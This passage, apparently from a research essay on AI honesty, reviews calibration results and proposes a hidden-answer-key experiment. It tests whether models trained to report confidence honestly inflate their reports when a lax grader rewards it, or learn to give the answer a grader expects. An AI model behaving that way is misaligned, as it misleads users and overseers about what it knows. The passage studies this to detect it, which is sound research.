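| Rodriguez and Rohrbach | Share of questions answerable with at most 5% errors | 0.8% → 42.4% | 4.9% → 15.9% |

All three methods helped outside the training data, but none made the models' confidence there reliable. The result in the last row is also better than a user would get, because Rodriguez and Rohrbach used the test answers to find the 5% cutoff. With HotpotQA training, their method raised the share in other subjects from 12.3% to 23.6%, but on a smaller model the share fell from 7.8% to 5.0%.

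### A test with a hidden answer key

All these tests use questions with known answers. They show whether a model that learned to report its confidence honestly still does so on a new subject, which is easier than doing so on questions that nobody can grade. They also can't distinguish Friedl and colleagues' two agents, because an agent that reports what a well-informed grader would accept looks honest whenever the grader has the right answer.

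A better test would withhold the answers during training and use them afterward to score the model. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) is a partial precedent. It trained models through peer prediction on questions with known answers, but used the answers only to calculate accuracy. To test transfer, researchers could train one copy of a model on checkable questions with Damani and colleagues' reward and another with the right-or-wrong reward. Both copies would then report their confidence on questions from subjects in which training had never checked an answer. An outside group could hold the answers to these questions, or the questions could be forecasts that resolve after training, which would also ensure that the answers weren't in the pretraining text.

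Each copy would need two versions. The first would receive no grades on the hidden questions, to show whether honest reporting spreads by itself. The second would also train on similar questions with a grader that accepts claims without checking them, to show whether honest reporting persists when inflated reports are rewarded. If reports depend on what was rewarded for each type of question, the second version should stay honest on checkable questions and inflate its reports on the hidden ones. If a general habit of honesty is strong enough, the second version's reports should stay close to the first's.

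The hidden set should include questions on which a grader would probably accept a wrong answer, either because of a common misconception or because only the model has seen the relevant document. These questions would help distinguish an honest policy, which would answer from its own evidence, from one that had learned to predict the grader and would give the answer the grader expects. Researchers should also sample each answer several times and report calibration separately for answers the model always repeats. Otherwise, good calibration on answers that vary could hide overconfidence in wrong answers that stay the same.

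By the earlier bound, about 600 answers per group would be enough to detect an inflation of 0.1. The researchers would have to choose the final models and comparisons before opening the answer key. If they opened it first and kept whichever model looked most honest, they would be using the hidden answers as another set of grades.
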